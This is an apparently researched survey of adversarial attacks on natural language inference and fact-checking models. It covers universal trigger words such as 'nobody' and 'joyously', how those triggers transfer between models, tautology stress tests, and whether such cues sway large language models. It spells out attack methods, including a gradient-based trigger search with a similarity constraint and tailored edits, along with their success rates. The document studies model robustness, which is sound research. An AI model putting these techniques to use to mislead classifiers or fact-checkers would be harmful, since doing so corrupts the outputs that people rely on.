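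No such test has turned up for MultiNLI or for ANLI, a later dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool existing models. The nearest substitute comes from sentiment analysis, where Song and colleagues moved their fluent triggers between the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), made up of sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, made up of whole reviews. They also moved triggers between an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and BERT, both trained on SST. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

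| Triggers found on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

Triggers kept slightly less of their effect on average when the dataset changed (about 28 points) than when the model changed (about 33), as the explanation predicts. But the difference is small compared with the spread within each pair of rows, and IMDB's longer reviews may dilute a short trigger. Both datasets also consist of opinions about films, so a word that accompanies bad reviews in one will often do so in the other. Workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI in the same way, but the premises differ widely, so these results are a poor guide to how well an NLI trigger would transfer.

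The evidence supports the shared-data explanation for models trained on SNLI, but its prediction about models trained on other NLI data remains untested. Recent work on transfer doesn't test it either. Gupta and colleagues studied image classifiers and language models but not NLI. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, found short texts that carry over from one task to another, but a single general-purpose model performed all the tasks.

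## Does the added word change the correct answer?

A changed prediction is an error only if the gold label still holds after the word is added. Wallace and colleagues scored each altered SNLI pair against the label of the unaltered pair, and they do not report having people label the new sentences. Atanasova and colleagues, who designed the fact-checking attack, reject the assumption that the original label still holds. They write that NLI triggers also change the meaning of the text, so the model's new prediction is correct. On that view, near-zero accuracy on entailments shows only that the models responded to the added word's meaning.

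### Four words in front of one sentence

The premise of the running example is "Two dogs are running through a field", and the entailed hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors." Four of the published entailment triggers affect it differently:

- **"nobody There are animals outdoors."** English has no sentence of this form, so the correct label is entailment if the reader ignores the word and contradiction if the reader takes it as a denial.
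- **"never There are animals outdoors."** This is closer to English, because "Never are there animals outdoors" is grammatical. If two dogs are in a field now, that claim is false, so contradiction has a better case here than with "nobody".
- **"sad There are animals outdoors."** A reader may attach "sad" to the animals. The caption doesn't mention the dogs' mood, so neutral would be right. A reader who takes "sad" as the writer's own comment will still choose entailment.
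- **"championship There are animals outdoors."** The word has no clear role. It might be a heading, or the animals might be competing in something, and none of the three labels suits a sentence that a reader can't interpret.

Some altered hypotheses are easier to repair. In an example from Verma and Agarwal, the premise describes a woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor, and the altered hypothesis reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside." Replacing "a woman" with "nobody" produces a sentence that contradicts the premise. The correct label after adding "nobody" may therefore vary between hypotheses.

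DA mostly predicts contradiction after "nobody" and "never", and neutral after "sad" and "championship". Some readers would defend at least the first three answers. The case for DA is stronger if Wallace and colleagues used its basic version, which ignores word order. That version can't distinguish "sad There are animals outdoors" from "There are sad animals outdoors", for which neutral is the correct label. It also can't distinguish the altered sentence with "never" from "There are never animals outdoors", which is a contradiction. If DA had kept its original prediction, it would have been wrong about both of these ordinary English sentences. But ESIM does use word order, and its accuracy on entailments fell just as far.

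### What an added word can do to a label

Let h be the hypothesis and c whatever the added word contributes. If a reader treats the word as an extra claim, the new hypothesis is "h and c". Anything that implies "h and c" also implies h, so the extra claim can't create an entailment, but it can remove one if the premise doesn't entail c. If the reader treats the word as a denial, the new hypothesis is "not h", and different rules apply.

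| Original label | Correct label if the word adds a claim | Correct label if the word denies the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | entailment if the premise supports the claim, otherwise neutral or contradiction | contradiction |
| Neutral | neutral, or contradiction if the claim conflicts with the premise or the hypothesis | neutral |
| Contradiction | contradiction | entailment |

The rule for added claims has exceptions, because an added word doesn't always make a claim stronger. The premise "No brown dogs are barking" leaves open whether the hypothesis "No dogs are barking" is true. Adding "brown" to the hypothesis makes it identical to the premise, so the premise now entails it. Such cases need a negation or a similar word elsewhere in the hypothesis, and most SNLI hypotheses are plain descriptions.

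In the table, the neutral pairs best test the claim that the models' new answers are right. Once "nobody" is added, DA labels 91.54% of these pairs contradiction, and ESIM gets only 0.53% right. But neutral is still the correct label, whether the reader ignores "nobody" or takes it as a denial. If a caption doesn't establish whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that they are not. "Nobody" could instead be read as a separate claim that no one is present, which would favour the models because many captions describe people. That reading is strained, however, and the neutral results are better evidence of a mistake than the better-known entailment results.

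The models probably don't treat negative words as denials, even though their predictions on entailments are the ones a denial would call for. If they did, putting "never" before the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch" should produce an entailment prediction, because the caption implies that the dogs are not on a couch. A search for words that make models misclassify contradictions should then have found "never" or "no". Instead, Wallace and colleagues list "joyously", "anticipating", "talented", "impress" and "inspiring". Their search for words that produce entailment predictions did return "not", but that attack largely failed.

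When a trigger flips a contradiction, the model is almost certainly wrong. In an example from Verma and Agarwal, the premise describes a person in red and black standing outside a cracked wall, while in the hypothesis, the person is falling through the ionosphere. Adding "anxiously" to the front of the hypothesis changes ELECTRA's prediction from contradiction to neutral, but the person's state of mind doesn't affect whether both descriptions can be true.

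### Random words, and a rival explanation of transfer

The random words that lowered ELECTRA's accuracy on entailments by 19 points turned most of the lost entailments into neutral predictions, which is about what unsupported claims should do. The share of neutral pairs that ELECTRA labelled entailment fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.0%, and the share of contradictions it labelled entailment stayed between 1% and 2%. Part of the 19-point loss may therefore not be error, since a strict reader might also refuse to accept a hypothesis that begins with an unexplained "diners" or "road".

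This can't explain the much larger loss from triggers. "Road" and "cats" are both common nouns that most captions don't support, so if only lack of support mattered, they would cause similar losses. The difference must come from the words' meanings or from the labels they accompanied in training. Another of Verma and Agarwal's examples helps to separate the two. The premise has a youth kicking a football, and the altered hypothesis is "cats a funny human kicking." The mention of cats doesn't conflict with anything in the premise, so the pair should stay neutral, but ELECTRA predicts contradiction.

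The meaning of the added words, rather than shared dataset artefacts, could also explain why their effects transfer between models. Anyone who understands "never" would reject "Never are there animals outdoors" as a description of the photo. ESIM, DA and ELECTRA could change their answers together for the same reason, whatever labels "never" had in SNLI. The transfer of negative words is therefore weak evidence for shared artefacts, while the transfer of "cats" is stronger evidence because its meaning doesn't justify the new answer. In the proposed comparison between models trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, both explanations predict that "never" would affect both models, so only words like "cats" could distinguish the explanations.

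### Adding a statement that is always true

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues found a way to add words without changing the label in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). They began with 100 errors that the best sentence-encoding model for MultiNLI had made on matched text. In 29% of these, the model seemed to rely on how many words the two sentences shared. In 13%, a strong negation had led it to predict contradiction. For example, the model predicted a contradiction between the premise that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling and the hypothesis that people no longer attend it enthusiastically.

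They then built stress tests from the MultiNLI development set by adding tautologies, statements that are true in every possible situation:

- The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis.
- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis.
- The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the end of every premise.

The entailed hypothesis about the dogs becomes "There are animals outdoors and false is not true." If the added clause is always true, the new hypothesis is true in exactly the same situations as the original, so the correct label stays the same, whether it is entailment, neutral or contradiction. "Not" applies only to its own clause and doesn't negate the rest of the sentence.

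A phrase that doesn't change the logic might still confuse people, so Naik and colleagues had three annotators label altered pairs. Their labels matched the gold label for 91% of pairs in the word-overlap test and 85% in the length test. Individual annotators matched the gold label 88.7% of the time on unaltered MultiNLI, so the additions made little difference. Naik and colleagues give no separate figure for the negation test, where the odder wording may have lowered agreement somewhat.

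*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tested the large versions of the transformers BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the same test sets. The table combines the two studies and gives accuracy in per cent on matched text. The first five models are recurrent networks, and CBOW adds up word vectors.

| Model | No addition | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Five additions to the premise |
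|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's model | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |

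These losses reflect much clearer errors than any in the trigger experiments. The six older models lost an average of 17 points with "and true is true" and 23 with "and false is not true". Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than recurrent networks. The transformers were more accurate on every test, and additions to the premise barely affected them. But on the negation test they lost 29 to 31 points, more than five of the six older models did.

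On the negation test, Naik and colleagues found that the extra errors were false neutrals. False contradictions did not increase, even though the test adds "not" and the negative word "nobody" makes models predict contradiction. On the word-overlap test, false neutrals rose from 33% to 85% of all errors for Chen and colleagues' model, and from 35% to 86% for InferSent. Naik and colleagues argue that the tautology adds words that don't occur in the premise, and that the models predict neutral when the two sentences share fewer words. The tautology tests therefore confirm that irrelevant additions cause errors, but the effect is more like that of random words than that of "nobody".

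On the negation test, BERT and XLNet both mislabelled entailments as neutral. Aspillaga and colleagues report figures of 93% for BERT and 91% for XLNet, but don't specify what these are percentages of. BERT's figure can't be a share of all its errors, because 93% of those would be more pairs than the test set has entailments. It could be a share of all entailments, or of only the errors that the tautology added. In either case, BERT labelled at least three-quarters of the entailments neutral. Adding a phrase that doesn't change the correct label can therefore do nearly as much damage as the triggers, although the overall accuracy of 57.3% doesn't show it.

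RoBERTa made the opposite mistake and mostly labelled neutral pairs as entailments. No reading of the tautology could justify that, because a statement that is always true can't provide the support missing from the premise.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the word-overlap explanation. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points. As they repeated the phrase up to five times, accuracy rose almost to its original level, although each repetition reduced the hypothesis's overlap with the premise. XLNet may treat the repeated phrase as filler, but they did not test this.

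Larger models do better but still make errors. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and OPT models. For each stress test, they report the best score among models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary test data. These best scores ranged from 76.8% to 90.6%, and the model that scored 76.8% did 14.4 points better on ordinary data. A typical model in the group presumably did worse on the stress tests.

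### Before the sentence or after it

The tautologies differ from triggers in position as well as meaning. They are joined to the end of the sentence by "and", while "nobody" is added to the front with nothing separating it from the rest. A word at the front is easier to mistake for the subject, or for a negation of everything after it.

Wallace and colleagues define their attack for triggers at the front or end of an input, but put their SNLI triggers only at the front. They compared the two positions on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by moving triggers optimised for the front of a paragraph to its end. The success rate against the BiDAF model fell from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who" questions, from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when" and from 42.9% to 31.6% for "where", but rose from 31.6% to 37.4% for "why". Position clearly matters on SQuAD, but its paragraphs are much longer than SNLI hypotheses,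 so the figures don't carry over to SNLI.

Two simple variations would connect the tautology tests with the triggers. "False is not true and there are animals outdoors" moves the tautology to the front. "There are animals outdoors and nobody is taller than himself" adds "nobody" inside a statement that is always true. If a model trained on SNLI predicted contradiction for the second, the prediction would be wrong, and the word "nobody" alone would be responsible.

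### Triggers chosen to preserve the meaning

Atanasova and colleagues tried to find triggers that were less likely to change the correct answer, using a RoBERTa model trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The ordinary search often returned negative words, and they argue that putting "none" before a supported claim produces a claim that the evidence actually refutes.

Their remedy was to add a second score to the search. Although their abstract describes the second model as an NLI model, their method section and results use one that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale up to 5. The search picks the word w that minimises

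(e_w − e) · ∇L + (o_w − o) · ∇L′

Here e and o are the current trigger word's vectors in the fact-checker and the similarity model, and e_w and o_w are the candidate replacement's vectors. L is the fact-checker's loss for the wrong label, and L′ is the similarity model's loss for the highest similarity between the claim with the trigger and the claim without it. In practice they weighted the two losses 0.6 and 0.4, because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting word.

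Without a trigger, the fact-checker's F1 score on supported claims was 0.938, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The ten best triggers from the ordinary search for "refuted" predictions cut it to 0.060 on average. When the search also included the similarity score, the average was 0.702. The table shows the top three words from each search. Without a trigger, the similarity score averages 5.13, slightly above the nominal maximum.

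| Search | Trigger | F1 on supported claims | Similarity to the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | only | 0.014 | 4.63 |
| | nothing | 0.017 | 4.29 |
| | nobody | 0.036 | 4.17 |
| With similarity score | never | 0.048 | 4.27 |
| | every | 0.637 | 4.61 |
| | didn | 0.719 | 4.99 |

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the added word leaves the correct label unchanged. The new search still selected "never", which hurt predictions nearly as much as "nobody". "Only" has about the same similarity as the average trigger from the new search, but it can change what a claim requires. For example, evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination doesn't support the claim that only Cyprus is one. Even "didn", a fragment of "didn't", had close to the maximum similarity score.

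The recovery from 0.060 to 0.702 suggests that many of the ordinary triggers worked by changing the meaning, as Atanasova and colleagues suspect. It doesn't measure how many, because the second score also restricts the search, which would weaken the attack even if every original trigger had preserved the label. Some damage remains when "never" is left out of the new search's ten triggers, since the average rises to about 0.77 but is still well below 0.938.

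Nobody labelled these claims by hand, but annotators did label the new claims that Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write around the trigger words. Their judgements show how difficult it is to control the label automatically. Even after an NLI model trained on SNLI had screened the claims, the intended labels matched the human ones poorly, with an F1 of 0.589. For triggers from the ordinary search, the method generated 52 claims for each of the three labels, and the annotators apparently judged that 85 of the 156 lacked enough evidence. "Not enough evidence" is fact-checking's counterpart to neutral, which is the expected label when a claim contains something the evidence doesn't support.

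The fact-checker still made real mistakes. Its F1 fell from 0.866 on the original claims to 0.635 on the claims generated with triggers chosen using the similarity score. The second figure was apparently measured against the human labels. The main weakness of this result is that people often disagreed about those labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.38. A third annotator settled the disputes.

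### What human labels would settle

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues provide the closest human evaluation of altered NLI pairs, though the attacks they studied were tailored to each input. They examined MultiNLI pairs altered by TextFooler, which replaces words with likely synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. One of the researchers tried to label the altered pairs and judged 35% of the TextFooler pairs and 17% of the DeepWordBug pairs invalid, because they made no sense or could have either of two labels.

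They then used GPT-4 to label pairs altered by these and three other attacks. For three of the five, the correct label had changed in about 40% of cases, averaged over the 19 models. They estimate GPT-4's error rate at 10–20%. On AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, the correct label changed in only 11% to 32% of cases. This makes sense, because replacing one word rarely turns a sports story into a business story but can easily break an entailment. The attacks they studied are at least designed to preserve meaning, whereas the trigger search on SNLI has no such constraint.

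No study appears to have had people label SNLI pairs with triggers added. A suitable study would repeat SNLI's procedure, with five votes per pair, and add an option for sentences that annotators can't interpret. It would show them the same hypotheses with no added word, with a random word and with a trigger, without telling them which was which.

Such a study is most needed for negative words and modifiers such as "sad" on entailments, where a reasonable reader could agree with the model's answer. It is less needed for tautologies, which annotators have mostly labelled as expected, or for "cats" on neutral pairs, where a sensible reading rarely supports the model's answer. The need is moderate for "nobody" on neutral pairs, because the models are right only if readers take the word as a claim that no one is there.

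When "nobody" is added to entailment pairs, DA labels 99.43% of them contradiction, so its accuracy against new human labels would be almost exactly the share of pairs that people also call contradictions. If that share were half, DA's accuracy would be about 50%, far better than the published 0.15% but well below its original 89.46%. Accuracy would stay near its original level only if people called about nine in ten of the altered pairs contradictions. A sample of 200 pairs would estimate that share to within about seven percentage points.

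## Why are contradictions harder to flip than entailments?

A single added word can cut accuracy on entailments to almost zero, but it leaves most contradictions correctly labelled. Triggers largely fail to produce entailment predictions, so an attacker who starts from a contradiction can realistically aim only for neutral. Words that push entailments to neutral are also much less effective on contradictions. When Arockiaraj and colleagues added "joyously", ESIM's accuracy on entailments fell from 91.0% to practically zero, but its accuracy on contradictions fell only from 79.5% to 59.5%.

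The table shows how DA and ELECTRA labelled contradictions, in per cent. The second row averages Wallace and colleagues' five triggers, and the ELECTRA figures come from Verma and Agarwal.

| Model | Added words | Predicts entailment | Predicts neutral | Predicts contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | none | 5.10 | 10.10 | 84.80 |
| | five triggers | 1.10 | 32.27 | 66.63 |
| ELECTRA | none | 1.31 | 7.63 | 91.06 |
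| | triggers from ESIM | 0.60 | 15.76 | 83.63 |
| | random words | 1.41 | 7.03 | 91.57 |

With each of the five triggers, DA's neutral predictions rose to between 29% and 36% and its entailment predictions fell. These were the five most damaging words, so a word that pushed a few pairs towards entailment might not be among them. But Arockiaraj and colleagues searched specifically for words that turn contradictions into entailments, and the most effective one they found, "amusing", left accuracy at 66.1%. Random sampling found "talents", which was almost as effective, at 66.7%. They don't report which labels the model predicted instead, and "amusing" looks more likely to favour neutral than entailment.

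### Lexical overlap

Wallace and colleagues suspect that models favour entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A trigger is the same for every pair, so it can't copy words from each premise. In the dogs-in-the-field example, the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch" shares only "are" and "a" with the premise, or two of its seven words (29%). Adding "joyously" lowers the overlap to two of eight (25%), which might make a model even less likely to predict entailment.

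The best-known evidence for such a bias comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). The paper introduced HANS, a test set with 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. In one example, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the hypothesis reverses who paid whom. A model that relies on overlap will wrongly predict entailment.

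They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, accepting either neutral or contradiction as correct when the premise didn't entail the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the part of HANS that tests overlap alone. SPINN is a network that uses each sentence's grammatical structure.

| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
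| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 2 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 |

In the rest of HANS, the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause from it. No model scored above 16% on these non-entailed pairs either. People also find the sentences harder than MultiNLI's, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why almost all of the models' errors are on non-entailed pairs.

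Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care." A model could learn that such a negation signals contradiction and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

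HANS shows that models will label a non-entailed hypothesis as entailed if the premise contains all its words. A fixed trigger can't create this overlap. SNLI has a similar pattern. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses consist entirely of premise words, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Because the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses with full overlap are entailments, so full overlap is about as strong a cue for entailment as "no" is for contradiction.

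But more than nine in ten entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain at least one word that the premise lacks, and DA still labels 89% of entailments correctly, so most of its entailment predictions must rest on something other than full overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorted test pairs by overlap and found that BERT and RoBERTa were strongly biased towards entailment only when overlap was complete. Between 80% and 100%, they showed no notable bias. When the sentences shared few words, the models were biased towards non-entailment, and this "reverse bias" covered a wider range of overlap. It may be more relevant to triggers than the bias that HANS tests, because an added word usually lowers overlap.

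Word overlap can explain why triggers don't produce entailment predictions, but not why so few contradictions become neutral. A neutral hypothesis doesn't need to repeat the premise, so a lack of shared words shouldn't stop "joyously" from working on contradictions as it does on entailments.

One way to test the overlap explanation is to raise overlap by putting the whole premise in front of the hypothesis, as in "Two dogs are running through a field and the pets are sitting on a couch." Overlap rises from 29% to 60% (9 of 15 words), but the correct label is still contradiction because the added clause only repeats the premise. If this addition produced no more entailment predictions than an unrelated clause of the same length, partial overlap would not explain why contradictions are harder to flip. A test of full overlap would need contradictions that use only premise words, as many HANS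 examples do.

### Cues already in the hypothesis

Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictions are harder to flip because their hypotheses already contain words that strongly indicate the label. On this view, adding a word can flip a contradiction only if the hypothesis lacks such words.

Let m be the model's score for contradiction minus its score for neutral, and suppose a trigger lowers m by d. The prediction flips to neutral only if d is greater than m. In an invented example, the mismatch between the two sentences contributes 2 to m, the word "sleeping" contributes another 3, and the trigger "joyously" subtracts 4. With "sleeping" in the hypothesis, m falls from 5 to 1 and the prediction stays the same, but without it, m falls from 2 to −2 and the prediction flips to neutral.

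As evidence, Verma and Agarwal report the combined frequency of the five words most strongly correlated with each label: 312 for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. This ranking of the labels matches the accuracy results, since contradictions lose the least accuracy and entailments the most. But two rankings of three labels would match by chance one time in six.

More seriously, they don't say which examples they counted. If they counted all of SNLI, the 312 occurrences would affect fewer than 0.2% of its roughly 190,000 contradictions. If they counted only their sample of about 1,000 validation contradictions, the five words could appear in up to 31% of them. Even then, at least 69% would contain none of the five, yet ELECTRA's accuracy on contradictions fell by only 7.4 percentage points. The explanation therefore works only if there are many more protective words than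 the five they counted.

Gururangan and colleagues report word frequencies as a share of each class's examples, and these don't support the idea that giveaway words are more common in contradictions. In SNLI, the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction each occur in 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, and together they cover at most 6.2%. One of the top five words for entailment occurs in 8.0% of entailments by itself.

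The competing-cues explanation is more convincing if it rests on how strong the cues are. In the *HypoNLI* counts for SNLI, the strongest cues for contradiction are the most one-sided, followed by those for neutral and then entailment. This ranking could also explain why neutral pairs are vulnerable even though they contain cues of their own. An attacker can add "nobody" to a neutral hypothesis that contains "vacation", but has no equally strong common word to add to a contradiction that contains "nobody".

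"Joyously" complicates this argument, because Verma and Agarwal found that it appeared only in neutral hypotheses. Adding it removes almost all correct entailment predictions, so its limited effect on contradictions must come from something about the contradictions themselves. That could be the cues they already contain or the model detecting a conflict between the sentences.

A useful count would measure how many contradictions contain at least one strong cue, not how often a few words occur. Poliak and colleagues plotted this for SNLI. For each threshold, they counted the sentences with at least one word whose share of occurrences with a single label was at least that high. But this count shows only how many contradictions strong cues could protect from flipping. If the competing-cues explanation is right, triggers should flip contradictions without strong cues much more often than those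 with them. The explanation would be wrong if both groups lost about the same share of correct predictions.

### Meaning

The asymmetry may also reflect what the words mean. An extra claim can make an entailment fail, but it doesn't ordinarily remove a contradiction. For example, pets running through a field can't also be on the couch, and adding the word "joyous" doesn't change that.

A model that understood this would behave much as ELECTRA did with Verma and Agarwal's random words, which lowered its accuracy on entailments but not on contradictions. This result is the best evidence for the meaning explanation, but the other explanations are also consistent with it. An unrelated word lowers overlap, and a weak cue should lower accuracy less on a label that strong cues support.

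Meaning can't explain why triggers flip some contradictions. DA's neutral predictions rose by 22 points on average, even though words such as "talented" and "inspiring" give no reason to doubt that the sentences conflict. Meaning explains at most part of the models' resistance to triggers.

The rule that added content doesn't repair a contradiction also has exceptions. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) has language models write context that makes two apparently contradictory statements compatible. Contradictions in SNLI are especially easy to repair this way, because many of them hold only if both sentences describe the same event. "Elsewhere, the pets are sitting on a couch" could describe different pets, and "Yesterday, the pets were sitting on a couch" could describe a different time, so neutral becomes a reasonable label for both.

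These exceptions provide a way to test the meaning explanation. A model that follows meaning should change more contradiction predictions to neutral when "elsewhere" is added than when "joyously" is added. If "joyously" changed more of them, as its link to neutral in the training data would suggest, meaning would not be the main influence on those predictions.

### Longer triggers and tailored attacks

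Contradictions can still be flipped, and all three explanations must account for this. In Song and colleagues' tests, the five-word trigger "mammals tall beings interact near" cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictions to 13.44%. This fits the competing-cues explanation, since several weak cues could together outweigh a strong one. It counts against meaning as a full explanation, because five added words are no more likely than one to resolve a conflict between the sentences.

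Some words in these longer triggers also appear to favour entailment. The five-word trigger contains "near", and the eight-word one contains both "near" and "objects". Wallace and colleagues found both words when they searched for entailment triggers, and both were among the few results that also had a very high PMI with that label. Longer triggers may therefore move some contradictions to entailment without adding much overlap, which would weaken the overlap explanation. Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether this happened.

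*RL-ATTACK* (2026) learns to tailor its edits to each hypothesis so that a model predicts any wrong label, and it reduces accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI to around 2% or below. If about a third of the test pairs are contradictions, the model can still label no more than about 6% of those contradictions correctly. Contradictions are therefore hard to flip with one fixed word, but not with edits tailored to each pair.

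This result doesn't favour any one explanation. A tailored edit can copy a word from the premise, remove a giveaway word, or replace the word that causes the contradiction. Replacing that word may also change the correct label.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would repeat the attack on contradictions sorted by their wording. It should include only pairs that the model labels correctly without a trigger, because contradictions without giveaway words are probably already harder to classify. Some of the contradictions should also have high overlap with the premise.

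Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg built suitable pairs for *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018). They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word with an incompatible one, then checked the results by hand. Applied to the dogs in the field, this method could give "Two dogs are walking through a field." The hypothesis shares six of its seven words with the premise and has no obvious giveaway word. The explanations predict different results after the attack:

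| Explanation | Giveaway word present | No giveaway word | No giveaway word, high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | almost no entailment predictions | almost no entailment predictions | more entailment predictions |
| Competing cues | few flips | many flips, mostly to neutral | many flips, mostly to neutral |
| Meaning | few flips | few flips | few flips |

The attack should use both neutral words, such as "joyously", and entailment words, such as "least". If it used only neutral words, a lack of entailment predictions would be weak evidence about overlap.

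The "hard" test examples that Gururangan and colleagues released are a convenient starting point, but they need further sorting. Since the hypothesis-only classifier mislabelled these examples, some of the contradictions may contain misleading cues for neutral or entailment. A trigger would flip such a pair more easily than one with no strong cues. Counting the words in each hypothesis would separate the two groups.

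If most of the cue-free contradictions flipped to neutral, that would be direct evidence for the competing-cues explanation, which has none so far. If they flipped as rarely as the other contradictions, giveaway words could not be the main reason contradictions are hard to flip, and the model would probably be responding to the conflict between the sentences. A few hundred pairs per group would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, because 300 pairs give a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the gap between entailments and contradictions is around 70 points or more for all three 2019 models.

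## Do large language models rely on the same cues?

The models in the SNLI trigger experiments learned the task from SNLI's own training pairs. A large language model can answer from instructions alone, so it may never have learned that "cats" signals a contradiction. But its training text may include NLI datasets, and ordinary English is enough to teach it what "never" means. Whether it relies on cues involves three separate questions:

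- Can it guess the label from the hypothesis when it has little else to go on?
- Does it use such cues on ordinary pairs, when it could compare the two sentences instead?
- Does one added word change its answer?

A model that can use cues may still base its predictions on the premise, as RoBERTa mostly did in Srikanth and Rudinger's test. A model might also rely on cues in ordinary pairs, where the cues usually agree with the label, yet keep the same prediction when a stray word is added to the front of a sentence.

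### Removing words instead of adding them

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every word of one part of speech from both sentences and measured how well models still chose the label. Without nouns, the premise about the dogs becomes "Two are running through a", and the contradictory hypothesis becomes "The are sitting on a." A reader can still see that running and sitting conflict, but can't tell who is running or sitting.

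The experiment covered eight language models. Four have downloadable weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and OLMo 3 in two sizes), and four run on a provider's servers (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). The prompt asked for a one-word answer. Seven models answered directly, but Grok 4.7 can't run without reasoning first. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on NLI data, was tested for comparison.

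Because the models start from different accuracies, the main measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact pairs, s_pert is the score on damaged pairs, and c is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% without nouns, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72. An R of 0 means the model has dropped to chance.

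Damaged input also pushes language models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MultiNLI pairs. Where a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed any constant preference by subtracting each answer's average score over all pairs before picking the highest. This correction raises DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI from 22 to 49.

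The table gives accuracy on intact pairs in per cent, and R without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over that dataset's three parts.

| Model | MultiNLI, intact | MultiNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
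| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw answers) | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, raw answers) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

Unlike MultiNLI's annotators, ANLI's were asked in each of three rounds to write hypotheses that would fool strong NLI models. If an annotator wrote a contradiction by adding "not", a model that associates "not" with contradiction would label it correctly, and the annotator would have failed to fool it. The method therefore discourages such habits but doesn't eliminate them. A hypothesis-only classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on each dataset scored 54.3% on MultiNLI and 42.0–43.1% on the three rounds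 of ANLI.

On MultiNLI, the four downloadable models have an R of 30–38 when only nouns and verbs remain. Restoring the adverbs, which include "not" and "never", raises R by 19 to 24 points, compared with only 1 to 5 on ANLI. The models may be using these adverbs as cues on MultiNLI, but a model that understood "not" would also improve when it was restored.

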